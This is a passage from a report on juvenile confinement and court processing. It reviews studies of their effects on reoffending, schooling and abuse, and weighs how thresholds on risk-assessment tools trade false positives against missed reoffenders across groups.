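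Judges' confinement rates for first cases ranged from about 6% to 18% after adjustment for neighbourhood, year and weapons charges. Young people who got strict, moderate and lenient judges were very similar in sex, race, age, poverty and special educational needs.

Aizer and Doyle estimate that custody lowered the chance of finishing high school by 12.5 percentage points and raised the chance of entering adult prison by age 25 by 23 points. The prison effect is large, since about a third of the whole court sample entered adult prison by that age. They estimate increases of 15 points in imprisonment for violent crime, 14 for property crime and 10 for drug crime. The increase for violent crime suggests that custody changed how the young people behaved, because courts usually imprison adults for serious violence regardless of any juvenile custody.

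These figures come from much smaller differences between judges. Getting the strictest judge instead of the most lenient one raised the chance of custody by about 12 points, lowered the chance of graduating by 1.6 points and raised the chance of adult prison by 3 points. Dividing the graduation and prison differences by 0.12 produces the large effects, but it also magnifies any error in them. If we allow for similarities among cases that share a judge, the plausible range is roughly 7 to 40 points for the increase in adult prison, and from no effect to a drop of 25 points for graduation.

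The estimate that custody lowers graduation by 12.5 points is also odd because only 9.9% of the court sample graduated. That rate is low partly because Aizer and Doyle counted pupils who moved to another school district as non-graduates. A 12.5-point drop is possible only if the young people concerned would otherwise have graduated more often than the rest.

That is possible, because the young people judges disagree about don't have the worst records. The effects also looked larger for those whose characteristics and charges made custody unlikely, and the drop in graduation was about twice as large for those with a non-violent first offence. Aizer and Doyle treat these subgroup results as suggestive, since few of the differences are statistically significant.

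### Louisiana

Eren and Mocan used the same approach on 7,371 young people born between 1979 and 1987, each with a single juvenile conviction. A computer randomly assigned first cases to judges within each court, and there were 73 judges in all. They differed more in strictness than the judges in Chicago. The same young person could be up to 29 percentage points more likely to go into custody with the strictest judge than with the most lenient.

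The near-zero effect on adult convictions combines two opposite effects. Custody raised the chance of an adult drug conviction by 28 percentage points, compared with an average of 16%. It lowered the chance of a property conviction and had no clear effect on violent convictions. About 95% of the drug convictions led to probation or a suspended sentence, so Eren and Mocan think most were for drug use. They suggest the stress of custody may have led to drug use, while job training inside facilities may have reduced property crime.

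Custody had no overall effect on high school graduation, but it lowered the graduation rate by 15 points for young people born between 1979 and 1982. Eren and Mocan explain the difference by an exit exam that Louisiana introduced in the 2000–2001 school year. The exam made it harder for young people who stayed out of custody to graduate, while the rate for those in custody was already low. However, when they moved the cutoff between the earlier and later birth years back by a year or two, the estimate became small and statistically insignificant.

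The Louisiana and Chicago results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies differ in what they compare:

- The Chicago study compares a stay of about six weeks with probation. In Louisiana, young people in secure custody stayed for almost a year on average, and some of the comparison group were also living away from home, in group homes or treatment facilities.
- The Chicago outcome is adult imprisonment, and the Louisiana outcome is any adult conviction. Most of Louisiana's extra drug convictions would not count as imprisonment.
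- Louisiana's facilities had individual plans that caseworkers reviewed every quarter, while programmes for young people outside secure custody were poor or missing. Eren and Mocan could not make the same comparison for Chicago.

Differences in race, sex and urban location don't seem to explain the gap. The Louisiana results held when Eren and Mocan looked only at the areas around New Orleans and Baton Rouge.

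### Detention before trial

About one in four young people with a US juvenile case are detained before their hearing. In *Pretrial Juvenile Detention*, Baron, Jacob and Ryan (2022) studied this group in Michigan by linking school records to juvenile petitions and adult arrests.

They could not use judges, because police officers and a small number of court referees make detention decisions informally. They matched detained pupils to pupils of the same race, sex, grade and school district who also had a petition that year but were not detained. They gave more weight to the matches with the most similar offences, court histories, test scores, attendance and suspensions. They found matches for 3,632 of the 5,288 detained pupils.

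Before matching, detained pupils were 61 percentage points less likely to graduate than other pupils. After matching, the gap was 8 points, about 18% compared with 26%. Detention also raised the chance of an adult arrest by age 19 by 9.4 points, from about 38% to 47%, with proportionally larger increases in arrests for felonies and for violence. The median stay was only 15 days. The journal version, *Pretrial juvenile detention* (Baron, Jacob and Ryan, 2023), reports slightly larger effects, with graduation down by 38% and adult arrests up by 27% in relative terms.

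Matching can only balance what the records contain. An officer who recommends detention may have seen a young person threaten someone, or know about friends who carry guns. Baron and colleagues give two reasons to think that such gaps don't explain the result. Detained and released pupils had similar records two years before the detention, and hidden differences would have to matter over four times as much as the recorded ones to cancel the effects. These checks are reassuring, but they would miss a problem that arose in a young person's life just before the arrest. The Michigan study is therefore weaker evidence of cause than the two studies that use judges.

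Another matched comparison, *The Impact of Pretrial Juvenile Detention on 12-Month Recidivism* (Walker and Herting, 2020), supports this. In more than 46,000 cases across 32 US jurisdictions, detention before trial was associated with a 33% increase in felony reoffending and an 11% increase in misdemeanour reoffending within a year.

Detention also has benefits, since it gets young people to court and keeps them from offending in the meantime. In Michigan, it reduced missed hearings by 0.8 percentage points, but only 2.2% of the young people who stayed at home missed one. Baron and colleagues could not measure how many offences detention prevented before the hearing. Evidence from elsewhere in juvenile justice suggests that some confinement prevents little crime. Ouss (2020) found that when the authority that decided on confinement also had to pay for it, confinement fell and crime did not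 rise.

### Evidence that confinement does no harm, or some good

The strongest result in favour of confinement for young people comes from Washington State. Its sentencing guidelines set a minimum and maximum term based on the seriousness of the offence and the young person's record (Washington State Institute for Public Policy, *Changes to Washington State's Juvenile Court and Juvenile Rehabilitation Jurisdiction*). Young people just on either side of a cutoff in the guidelines can be nearly identical but get very different punishments. Hjalmarsson (2009), in *Juvenile Jails*, used these cutoffs to estimate the effect of confinement and found that young people who had served time were less likely to be convicted again after release. The same was true of older, more experienced and violent offenders.

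This design has much the same strengths as the judge method, so we can't dismiss its result as weaker evidence. Aizer and Doyle suggest that the result may differ from theirs because young people near a sentencing cutoff may not be like those judges disagree about. They add that Hjalmarsson measured juvenile reoffending, which leaves out serious offences that prosecutors take to adult court. That second reason is probably not enough to explain the difference, because Aizer and Doyle found that custody made young people in Chicago more likely to return to juvenile court as well.

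For serious offenders, placement in an institution may do little to raise or lower reoffending. *Estimating a Dose-Response Relationship Between Length of Stay and Future Recidivism in Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Loughran, Mulvey and colleagues, 2009) compared young people in two large US cities who were sent to an institution with similar ones on probation. Placement had no overall effect on later arrests or self-reported offending. Longer stays brought little or no benefit. Like the Michigan study, this one relied on matching.

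Researchers disagree about whether longer stays do harm. The Sentencing Project, a US organisation that campaigns to reduce imprisonment, says many studies have found more reoffending after longer stays. Walker and Herting found a small effect: each extra day of pretrial detention added about 1% to the risk. Neither judge study could settle the question. In Louisiana, the effect on drug convictions looked larger for those who stayed more than 209 days, but the young people who stayed longest may have had more problems to begin with.

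Studies of older defendants also give some support to deterrence. *Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions* (Jordan, Karger and Neal, 2023) used the random assignment of judges in 70,581 adult felony cases in Chicago from 1990 to 2007. Among first offenders whom some judges would imprison and others would not, prison led to large and lasting reductions in new charges. Among repeat offenders, it reduced new charges only in the short term. The study covers the same city as Aizer and Doyle's and much the same period. The difference in results could therefore come from age, since adults don't have schooling for a six-week stay to cut short.

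*Processed as an Adult* (Loeffler, 2015) found that handling juvenile drug-distribution cases in the adult system reduced reoffending by 3 to 5%. The reduction was concentrated among those least likely to go to prison, so it is better evidence about the threat of adult punishment than about confinement.

### Whom do these estimates describe?

The judge studies estimate the effect of custody on young people whom a strict judge would confine and a lenient one would not. In the Louisiana study, this group was 42% of the sample. Any judge would have confined another 17%, and no judge would have confined the remaining 41%. The study can't show how custody affects either group.

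The young people judges disagree about are probably similar to those whose placement could depend on a risk score, since a score matters most when the judge could go either way. But a tool could also lead to custody for someone no judge in the study would have confined, especially if an agency makes placement the default above a threshold. If the Chicago subgroup results are right, the average effect would understate the harm to that person.

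These young people are also not the same as false positives, because some of them would have reoffended at home. We can work out how the two are related. Let p be the share who would offend if they stayed at home. Confinement may deter some of them, and it may push some of the others into crime, so:

average effect on offending = (1 − p) × share of the others pushed into crime − p × share of would-be offenders deterred

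Suppose 30 out of 100 young people would offend if left at home. If confinement raises the number of offenders by 15 and deters nobody, it has pushed 15 of the other 70 into crime, or 21%. If it deters 10 of the 30 and the number of offenders still rises by 15, it must have pushed 25 of the 70 into crime, or 36%. Even if the average effect is zero, confinement may have deterred 10 people and pushed 10 others into crime.

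Confining someone who would not have offended can't deter them or prevent a crime. For false positives, confinement can therefore only leave offending unchanged or increase it, and the average effect for a group that also includes true positives understates any such harm. Hjalmarsson's result may justify confining some young people in Washington who would have reoffended, but it doesn't show that confinement was good, or even harmless, for those who would not have.

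The same reasoning gives a rough figure for Chicago. If 30% of the young people on whom judges disagreed would have gone to adult prison anyway, an increase of 23 percentage points means that custody led to prison for at least 23 of the other 70 in every 100, or about a third. The 30% is an assumption, and someone can stay out of adult prison until 25 and still have a recorded new offence.

### Abuse inside facilities

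Studies of later crime and schooling don't measure what happens to young people while they are locked up. Most confined young people in the United States live in restrictive facilities that resemble adult prisons and jails, according to the Prison Policy Initiative. *Havens of Harm*, a Sentencing Project report (Mendel, Rovner and Lewis, 2026), found clear evidence or credible allegations of abuse between 2015 and 2026 in 247 juvenile detention and correctional facilities across 41 states and Washington, D.C.

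This shows that abuse is not limited to a few badly run places. It doesn't show how likely a young person is to be abused, because each facility counts once, whether it had one credible allegation or hundreds. Some of the allegations may be wrong, and the count leaves out abuse that nobody reported or investigated. For scale, the United States has about 625 juvenile detention centres, in addition to its correctional facilities.

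Surveys of young people measure the risk of abuse more directly. The organisation's earlier review, *Why Youth Incarceration Fails* (2023), reports that many current and former residents say staff or other residents physically or sexually abused them, and that most had witnessed abuse, often repeatedly.

Some young people face a higher risk than others. Brianna Suslovic and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied physical assaults by staff, using a 2018 federal survey of 6,910 young people in custody at 332 facilities. The Prison Policy Initiative reported their results in *New study finds confined neurodivergent youth of color are particularly vulnerable* (2025).

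| Group | Compared with | Odds of reporting an assault by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Black young people | White young people | 79% higher |
| Neurodivergent young people | Neurotypical young people | 59% higher |
| Neurodivergent young people of colour | White neurotypical young people | More than twice as high |

"Neurodivergent" refers to people with conditions such as autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and "neurotypical" to people without them. If 10% of white young people reported an assault and the odds were 79% higher for Black young people, about 17% of Black young people would have reported one.

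The survey can't show why the risks differ. Staff may treat Black and neurodivergent young people more violently, or courts may send them to more violent facilities. Either way, a mistaken placement is likely to harm them more, which could justify a higher threshold for them unless agencies make the facilities safe.

### Schooling and health

Custody can end a young person's education even when the stay is short. In Chicago, 62% of those who attended the detention centre's school never returned to a public school in the city, though many might have dropped out anyway. Aizer and Doyle also estimated that custody itself lowered the chance of being in school a year after the first hearing by about 21 percentage points, when the average was 67%.

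In Michigan, by contrast, detained pupils were 25% less likely than their matches to have dropped out in the year after detention and 17% less likely to miss a lot of school. They were also 32% more likely to receive special education, and Baron and colleagues think schools were giving them extra support. By the fifth year, however, they were 8% more likely to have dropped out. Part of the early improvement may not be real, because Michigan's records count lessons in a detention centre as school enrolment and the detained pupils were much more likely to be arrested again in the following year.

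Aizer and Doyle calculate that leaving school early accounts for only about 5% of the rise in adult imprisonment, so confinement seems to cause most of the rise in other ways.

Evidence about health is thinner, and less of it is causal.

| Finding | Place | Does it show that confinement was the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Schools more often classify young people as having an emotional or behavioural disorder after custody | Chicago | Probably, since the comparison uses judges of differing severity, but schools may have changed how they label pupils |
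| More special education after detention | Michigan | Only if the matching captured all the important differences |
| More drug convictions in adulthood, possibly from the stress of custody | Louisiana | Yes for the convictions, but stress is the researchers' suggested explanation |
| Worse mental health, less education and less stable work among those with the most time in custody | A 16-year follow-up by Northwestern University | No, this is an association |

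The longest follow-up, reported in *Northwestern study yields insights for improving outcomes for justice-involved youth* (2025), tracked young people who had been in detention. Those with the most incarceration were far less likely to live independently, complete their education or hold a steady job, and far more likely to struggle with their mental health. Those who had been to prison did worse than those who had spent time only in juvenile facilities or jails.

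Confinement could have caused these problems, but people who struggle with their mental health or can't find work are also more likely to be arrested again and so to spend more time in custody. Everyone in the study had already been in detention, so it has no comparison with similar young people who stayed at home, which matters most for a false positive.

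## Why might intervention harm low-risk young people most?

A high-risk label can lead to a court case, close supervision, a group programme or, at the harshest, custody. According to the risk principle, intensive responses reduce reoffending among high-risk people but do little for low-risk people, or even make them more likely to reoffend. The evidence that high-risk people benefit more is much stronger than the evidence that low-risk people are harmed.

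### The evidence for the risk principle

Andrews, Bonta and Hoge set out the risk principle in 1990. Lowenkamp and Latessa (2004), in *Understanding the Risk Principle*, list seven meta-analyses in which programmes had two to six times as much effect when they focused on higher-risk people. In one meta-analysis of 85 studies, programmes that took mostly higher-risk people cut reoffending by 11%, compared with 2% for programmes that also took low-risk people. Another found a fourfold difference among young offenders.

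Ratios like these don't show harm, because they can arise even when a programme helps every group by the same proportion. If a programme cuts everyone's chance of reoffending by a quarter, a group with a 60% chance drops to 45%, a gain of 15 points, while a group with a 12% chance drops to 9%, a gain of three. The effect in percentage points is five times as large in the high-risk group. *Deconstructing the risk principle* describes a jobs programme that reduced reoffending among high-risk participants but not among low-risk or medium-risk ones. It had no effect on the low-risk group, so it isn't evidence that intervention harms them.

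The main evidence of harm is Lowenkamp and Latessa's own study in Ohio, which compared 13,221 people placed in 38 halfway houses and 15 other community-based facilities with people who got supervision only, over two years. The table counts the programmes in their charts and adds two, labelled KK and MM, that each cut reoffending among high-risk people by more than 30 points.

| Reoffending compared with supervision only | Low-risk people | High-risk people |
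|---|---|---|
| Programmes with more reoffending | 23 of 36 | 11 of 38 |
| Programmes with less reoffending | 12 of 36 | 27 of 38 |
| All programmes together | 4 points more | 8 points less |
| Programme KK | 29 points more | 32 points less |
| Programme MM | 7 points more | 34 points less |

The journal version, Lowenkamp and Latessa's *Increasing the effectiveness of correctional programming through the Risk Principle* (2005), used statistical matching on a sample of adults. Matching is a particular problem for the low-risk group because an official who sends a low scorer to a halfway house may know something worrying that the score left out. That person would then do worse than other low scorers even if the programme did no harm.

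The figures for single programmes are also noisy. Each programme had about 250 people, and only some of them were low-risk. If a programme took 50 low-risk people and 20% of them went to prison, chance alone could move that figure by 11 points either way. The four-point average is therefore a better guide than the 29 points for programme KK.

Other reviewers are cautious about what the principle says about low-risk people. *Establishing a Risk-Dosage Research Agenda* describes the reductions in reoffending for this group as "minimal, if not iatrogenic", meaning that the treatment may cause harm. A Government of Canada review supports the principle but finds no clear definition of "low risk" in the literature.

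### Are false positives low-risk?

The Ohio figures describe people who scored low but went into an intensive programme. A false positive scored high, so the figures apply to him only if his score was wrong, perhaps because heavier policing lengthened his record or an assessor misread him. Officials would then be treating a low-risk person as high-risk. Child Trends argues that if tools overstate the risk of young people of colour, those young people may get the interventions that make low-risk people more likely to offend.

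Other false positives have accurate scores. If 45% of the young people with a certain score reoffend, the other 55% are false positives, and nobody can identify them in advance. Under the risk principle, everyone with that score should get the programme, and it may work on average.

Suppose 100 people score high and 50 of them would reoffend without a programme. If the programme stops 12 of those 50 from reoffending but causes four of the other 50 to reoffend, the total falls from 50 to 42. That matches the Ohio average of eight points, and evaluators would call the programme a success. But it had no reoffending to prevent among the 50 false positives, and it caused four of them to reoffend.

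### Court or diversion?

Diversion means handling a case outside the formal court process, with or without a programme. Trials that assign young people at random to court or diversion are the best test of whether the formal process itself does harm. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) combined 29 such trials, published between 1973 and 2008, with 7,304 young people in total.

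In the 27 trials that reported how many people reoffended, processing increased reoffending by 0.11 standard deviations at the first follow-up (95% interval from a decrease of 0.02 to an increase of 0.24). At the longest follow-up, about a year on average, the increase was 0.15 (0.04 to 0.27). An increase of that size would, for example, raise the share of a group who reoffend from 40% to about 47%. Excluding two trials with serious flaws raises the estimates slightly.

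Because these trials assigned young people at random, they can support a causal claim, but only about court compared with whatever the alternative offered. Court processing did worse than diversion with services, such as family counselling, by 0.16, though this estimate is uncertain. When the alternative was release, the difference was close to zero. Researchers at Michigan State University ran 12 of the 27 trials, mostly of their own programme, and found an average effect of 0.20, compared with 0.03 in the other trials. Much of the apparent harm of going to court may therefore come from missing a good programme. About three-quarters of the trials date from before 1990.

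The risk principle implies that processing should do most harm to young people with little or no record. The trials point the other way.

| Share of the sample with a previous offence | Trials | Effect of processing on reoffending | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over two-thirds | 8 | 0.29 increase | 0.03 to 0.54 increase |
| One-third to two-thirds | 2 | 0.30 increase | 0.12 to 0.49 increase |
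| Under one-third | 9 | 0.06 increase | 0.20 decrease to 0.31 increase |
| None | 3 | 0.31 decrease | 0.73 decrease to 0.11 increase |

Only three trials covered first offenders, so the result in the last row could easily be due to chance. The pattern may also fit the principle better than it seems to. If services help high-risk people most, young people with long records had the most to lose by going to court instead of a diversion programme. Court processing may also have been a mild intervention for many first offenders, since Petrosino and colleagues note that their cases may have ended in dismissal or light probation.

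The largest recent comparison found worse outcomes for first offenders who went to court than for those whom officials diverted. Cauffman, Beardslee and colleagues (2020), in *Crossroads in juvenile justice*, followed 1,216 boys aged 13 to 17 for five years after their first arrest in California, Louisiana or Pennsylvania. They included only charges, such as theft and simple assault, for which officials sent 35% to 65% of first offenders to court. They weighted the 547 boys who went to court and the 669 who were diverted so that the two groups were similar on 33 background measures.

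Within five years, police rearrested about 60% of the boys who went to court and 43% of the others. About 28% of the court group and 17% of the others spent time locked up. Boys who went to court did no better on any outcome, and the results did not differ significantly by race or by age at first arrest.

Cauffman and colleagues selected charges on which officials often disagreed, which made the two groups more alike than in most such studies. They say their design still can't establish cause, because an official may have reacted to something the study didn't measure. The 17-point gap is also much larger than one would expect from the trials, though the trials had shorter follow-ups.

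Not all boys may react in the same way. In a study of more than 1,200 first-time offenders by Emily Robertson and colleagues, the link between going to court and reoffending may have depended on callous-unemotional traits, according to ACAMH's *Is formal processing through the juvenile justice system linked with an increased risk of reoffending?*

The most striking figures come from Montreal, where Gatti, Tremblay and Vitaro (2009), in *Iatrogenic effect of juvenile justice*, studied 779 boys from poor neighbourhoods whom researchers had followed since kindergarten. The juvenile court had intervened with 113 of them. These boys had seven times the odds of an adult criminal record by age 25 that the others had, after adjustment for family income, parental supervision, impulsivity, friends and self-reported delinquency. Multiplying the odds by seven would raise a 15% chance of an adult record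 to 55%.

| Strictest measure the court imposed | Boys | Odds of an adult record, compared with no court intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision (such as community work) | 48 | 2.3 times |
| Supervision (such as probation) | 36 | 14 times |
| Placement in an institution | 29 | 38 times |

The last figure is based on so few boys that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 134. Gatti and colleagues argue that more severe measures do more harm, on the grounds that boys who got different measures had similar childhoods. But average early delinquency and impulsivity both rose with severity, and the groups were too small to show that these differences were just chance. The analysis also didn't adjust for the offences that brought the boys to court. The Montreal study is consistent with harm from intervention, but its odds ratios are unreliable estimates of the size of that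 harm.

Contact with the police may increase offending even without a court case. *Does Early Adolescent Arrest Alter the Developmental Course of Offending into Young Adulthood?* used matching on 1,293 young people and followed them for 15 years. Those arrested at 14 or younger offended more often and more seriously into early adulthood, regardless of sex or race, and later arrests didn't account for the difference. Matching can miss unrecorded differences between the groups.

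### Contact with more delinquent peers

Lowenkamp and Latessa's first explanation for harm to low-risk people is the other people they meet in a programme. They also suspect that more sophisticated offenders manipulate less mature or less able participants.

*When interventions harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) is the best-known account of peer influence. It argues that delinquent friends reward each other's talk and behaviour, a process it calls "deviancy training", and that programmes can have the same effect by bringing such young people together. The evidence comes from two experiments. In the Adolescent Transitions Program, teachers reported more problem behaviour a year later among adolescents who had attended group sessions than among the comparison group. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in 1939, researchers matched boys in pairs and gave one boy from each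 pair years of mentoring, tutoring and other help. Thirty years later, more of the helped boys had bad outcomes than of the boys they were matched with, and those repeatedly sent to summer camp did especially badly.

Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005), in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, think this evidence is weak. In the Adolescent Transitions Program, parents did not report the same deterioration, and several key results were only marginally significant. In the older study, counsellors chose which boys went to camp, so they may have picked those who were already struggling. The camps were not full of delinquents, and the harm did not appear in evaluations at the end of treatment or 5 to 10 years later.

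Weiss and colleagues combined 66 studies of treatments for aggressive or delinquent young people. Treatments with a peer group had an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for those without one, and were less likely to have a negative effect. Of their 18 statistical tests, 17 did not support the idea that groups do harm. However, studies with poor results seemed to be missing from the published record, which probably makes both kinds of treatment look more effective than they are.

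Their general argument is that a weekly session adds little to the time that delinquent adolescents already spend with delinquent friends. That is convincing for outpatient therapy, but not for a low-risk boy in a residential facility, who may have had few delinquent friends before and now lives with delinquent peers all day. The meta-analysis therefore gives little reassurance about placement.

The evidence conflicts on whether low-risk young people are more easily influenced. Dishion and colleagues found that high-risk young people were more vulnerable to being grouped together. Other researchers, cited by Weiss and colleagues, suspect that young people without a serious history are easier to sway. Even if low-risk young people are not more easily influenced, a facility could harm them more because it is a greater change in the company they keep.

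In the Crossroads data, boys who went to court reported slightly more delinquent friends over the following five years than boys whom officials diverted. The difference was only 0.07 on a five-point scale, so peers probably explain little of the gap in rearrests in this study. However, most of those boys stayed at home.

### Labels and closer surveillance

An official label can change how young people see themselves, how teachers and employers treat them, and how closely the police watch them. Each of these could raise the number of recorded offences, but only the first two would make the young person offend more.

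Self-reports help to separate changes in offending from changes in detection. In Crossroads, the boys who went to court had about 60% higher odds of rearrest in a given year than diverted boys. Their odds of reporting violence were only about 20% higher, and they reported about the same number of different offences. Courts also supervised them for longer, typically 6 to 12 months instead of 1 to 6. This suggests that closer monitoring accounts for a good part of the gap in arrests. Police also rearrested 53% of Black and Hispanic boys and 36% of white boys, although their self-reported offending did not differ.

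Some trials do suggest a change in behaviour. Klein (1986) randomly assigned arrested young people to court, to social services or to release with no further action, and those who were released had the best official records. In Petrosino and colleagues' figures, processing in that trial increased recorded reoffending by 0.48 standard deviations and self-reported offending by 0.32. Across the five trials with self-reports, processing increased self-reported offending by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, but the confidence interval included no effect. Four of the five found more offending after processing, and the exception was one of the two badly flawed trials.

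The best-known research on labelling by agencies follows about 4,300 people who grew up in Edinburgh. In *Youth Justice?*, McAra and McVie (2007) argue that the working culture of youth justice agencies leads them to label certain kinds of young people and keep "recycling" them through the system. The Nuffield Foundation's *Causes and Impact of Offending and Criminal Justice Pathways* (2022) later grouped people from the same cohort by their convictions up to age 34. A "chronic" group of 64 were still being convicted in their thirties, while a group of 294 had mostly stopped by 30.

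At 13 and 14, the two groups had reported similar numbers of serious offences. The biggest difference between them was that schools and justice agencies had identified far more of the chronic group as troublesome by about age 12. The chronic group then reported more serious offending at 15 and 16. Early labelling may have harmed them, or teachers and officials may have noticed the children with the deepest problems. We can't tell from this study which explanation is right.

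### Losing school, family and work

Low-risk people usually have more to lose from intervention. Lowenkamp and Latessa point out that someone is low-risk partly because he has a job or school place, a supportive family and law-abiding friends, and that he can lose all of these during six months in a residential programme. The same programme would disrupt less in the life of a young person who has already left school.

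In Crossroads, 71% of the boys who went to court finished high school or an equivalent within five years, compared with 78% of the diverted boys. The boys who went to court were also less likely to be enrolled in school, but equally likely to have a job. McAra and McVie's *Youth Crime and Justice* (2010) treats school exclusion in the early teens as a critical moment that can keep young people offending. The University of Edinburgh describes exclusion as the most significant of the childhood adversities that the research links to persistent serious offending.

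Lost schooling may cause less crime than these findings suggest, since it explained little of the rise in adult imprisonment after custody in Chicago. But the Chicago subgroup results fit the idea that people with more to lose suffer more. Losing an education seriously harms a young person wrongly flagged as high risk, even if he never commits a crime.

### When a young person gets too little

The opposite mistake is to leave alone someone who needed help or containment. If he goes on to rob or assault people, his victims suffer much of the harm. A Home Office survey of people aged 10 to 25 in the early 2000s found that a small group of prolific offenders committed a disproportionate share of offences, including serious ones. They had started offending earlier than others, and the researchers wanted agencies to reach them early.

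Some evidence supports intervening early. Petrosino and colleagues cite two Pennsylvania studies in which young people whom courts dealt with earlier were less likely to have an adult conviction. Their three trials of first offenders also tended to favour processing. But nine trials that measured the seriousness of later offences showed no sign that processing reduced it, so there is little evidence that a court case by itself protects victims.

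High-risk people also lose out when an agency withholds a programme that works. On the Ohio averages, a programme prevents eight people from reoffending for every 100 high-risk people it admits, and causes four more to reoffend for every 100 low-risk people. Total reoffending therefore falls as long as the programme admits fewer than two low-risk people for each high-risk person. An agency that counted only offences could accept many misplaced people. But the programme would harm some people to benefit others, and counting only offences leaves out abuse and lost schooling.

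Unequal error rates can also mean that one group misses out on help. The Canadian probation officers who used the SAVRY to plan services missed future violence more often among white than Indigenous young people, and missed non-violent offending more often among South Asian than white young people. Lower false positive rates may have spared white and South Asian young people some unnecessary intervention while leaving more of them without support.

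Lowering a tool's threshold would not reach many of the most serious offenders, because no agency ever assesses them. In Edinburgh, 713 people reported serious offending at every stage of the study in their teens. Only 21% had been referred to juvenile justice for an offence by 16, and 48% were still unknown to any justice agency at 34.

Treating every young person who commits a serious offence as a future criminal would be a much larger mistake. About 1,200 of the 3,648 people in Edinburgh with few or no convictions had also reported at least one serious offence as teenagers, a category that included riding in a stolen car. That is about 19 people for every member of the chronic group.

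## How can false positives and the damage they do be reduced?

An agency that wants to make fewer mistaken placements can move the threshold, improve the tool, or change what a high score leads to. The earlier calibrated example shows roughly how much each change would achieve. In that example, the tool has an AUC of 0.70 in both groups, and 32% of group A and 46% of group B reoffend. The agency flags everyone whose risk is at least 40%, so it wrongly flags 136 of every 1,000 young people in group A and 261 of every 1,000 in group B.

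### A separate threshold for each group

In 2016, the computer scientists Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalised odds, a standard that requires a tool to have the same false positive rate and the same hit rate in every group. An agency could meet it here by raising group B's threshold to a risk of about 55%, which would lower B's false positive rate from 48% to 20%, the same as A's. Because the two groups have identical ROC curves, their hit rates would also become equal, at 46%.

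| Threshold (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | Non-reoffenders flagged (A, B) | Reoffenders flagged (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40% | 20%, 48% | 136, 261 | 147, 349 |
| 40%, 55% | 20%, 20% | 136, 108 | 147, 212 |
| 33%, 47% | 33%, 33% | 228, 181 | 199, 287 |

In the second row, the tool falsely flags 153 fewer young people in group B, but it also stops flagging 137 who would reoffend. B's PPV rises to 66% while A's stays at 52%, so a flag is stronger evidence that a young person will reoffend if they are from B than if they are from A. The 290 young people who are no longer flagged have an average risk of 47%, while the agency still flags members of group A whose risk is 40%.

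The third row equalises the rates with the least harm, if the agency keeps its original view of the harms and the groups are the same size. As Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, the best rule under such a constraint has a different threshold for each group. The totals hardly change, with the agency flagging 409 non-reoffenders instead of 397 and 486 reoffenders instead of 496. But it flags 92 more of A's non-reoffenders and 80 fewer of B's. The Catalan repairs had the same drawback, because they wrongly flagged more Spaniards.

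Equalised odds is harder to meet when the tool ranks one group better than the other. Suppose that at an FPR of 20%, the tool flags 55% of reoffenders in one group and 46% in the other. No threshold lowers the first group's share to 46% while keeping its FPR at 20%, so the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro randomises some decisions. The agency could use the score for 74% of the first group and flag one in five of the rest at random. It would then wrongly flag as many young people as before and catch fewer reoffenders.

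Separate thresholds also mean that a young person from group A with a 45% risk gets the label while one from group B with a 50% risk may not. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, a paper on a Los Angeles programme, reply that any agency that gives up some accuracy for equity makes the same trade-off. If it picks a fairer but less accurate model, someone whom the more accurate model would have put on the list misses out, though the loss is harder to see. This is a good reason not to treat separate thresholds as uniquely unfair. However, the Los Angeles programme offers help, and missing a place on it is a smaller grievance than being locked up at a level of risk for which a member of another group would go home.

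Separate thresholds are easier to defend when police detect reoffending at different rates in different groups. If police catch group B's reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as group A's, a 55% risk of recorded reoffending in B and a 40% risk in A correspond to about the same chance of actually reoffending, so separate thresholds would hold both groups to the same standard. An agency would need evidence about detection rates to justify this, and the existing evidence supports different conclusions for drug offences and for violence.

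The law may also limit adjustments based on race. US courts apply heightened scrutiny when a government body explicitly bases decisions on race, although Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a compelling public interest can sometimes justify such decisions. Rodolfa and colleagues describe a dispute over *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about employment. One group of legal scholars suggests the ruling might bar any later adjustment of an algorithm by race. Others reply that the wrong in that case was withdrawing a benefit already awarded, so an agency could still adjust a tool for future decisions.

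### A threshold based on harm

Raising the threshold for everyone avoids most of these objections. Let C_FP be the harm of placing someone who would not have reoffended, and C_FN the harm of leaving at home someone who then reoffends. For a young person with risk r, placement has an expected cost of (1 − r) × C_FP, and staying at home has an expected cost of r × C_FN. Placement is the less harmful choice when:

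r > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a wrong placement is compared with a missed reoffender, even if nobody made that judgment deliberately. Setting the threshold at 40% means counting a wrong placement as two-thirds as bad as a missed reoffender. If a wrong placement is three times as bad, the corresponding threshold is 75%.

| Threshold for both groups | Harm of a wrong placement, compared with a missed reoffender | FPR (A, B) | Non-reoffenders flagged (A, B) | Reoffenders flagged (A, B) |
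|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Two-thirds as bad | 20%, 48% | 136, 261 | 147, 349 |
| 50% | Equally bad | 8%, 28% | 56, 150 | 83, 258 |
| 60% | 1.5 times as bad | 3%, 13% | 18, 69 | 37, 160 |
| 75% | 3 times as bad | 0.2%, 1.9% | 1, 10 | 5, 42 |

The number of wrongly flagged young people falls from 397 in the first row to about a dozen in the last. The gap between the groups' false positive rates shrinks from 28 percentage points to less than 2, but the ratio between those rates grows from 2.4 to about 9.

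The drawback of a 75% threshold is that the tool flags only 2% of A's reoffenders and 9% of B's. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 rarely estimates anyone's risk to be that high. If an agency believes that a wrong placement is three times as bad as a missed reoffender, it should almost never place anyone on the basis of such a tool.

Even these thresholds may be too low, because the formula counts every missed reoffender as someone whose offence placement would have prevented. A stay in a facility prevents offences in the community only while it lasts. Suppose a young person is certain to offend once in the coming year, with every week equally likely. A six-week stay has about a 12% chance of covering the right week. If the offence does 2.5 times as much harm as the stay, as is assumed in the 40% threshold, the stay prevents on average less than a third as much harm as it causes, so placement would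 be a mistake even though the young person is certain to reoffend.

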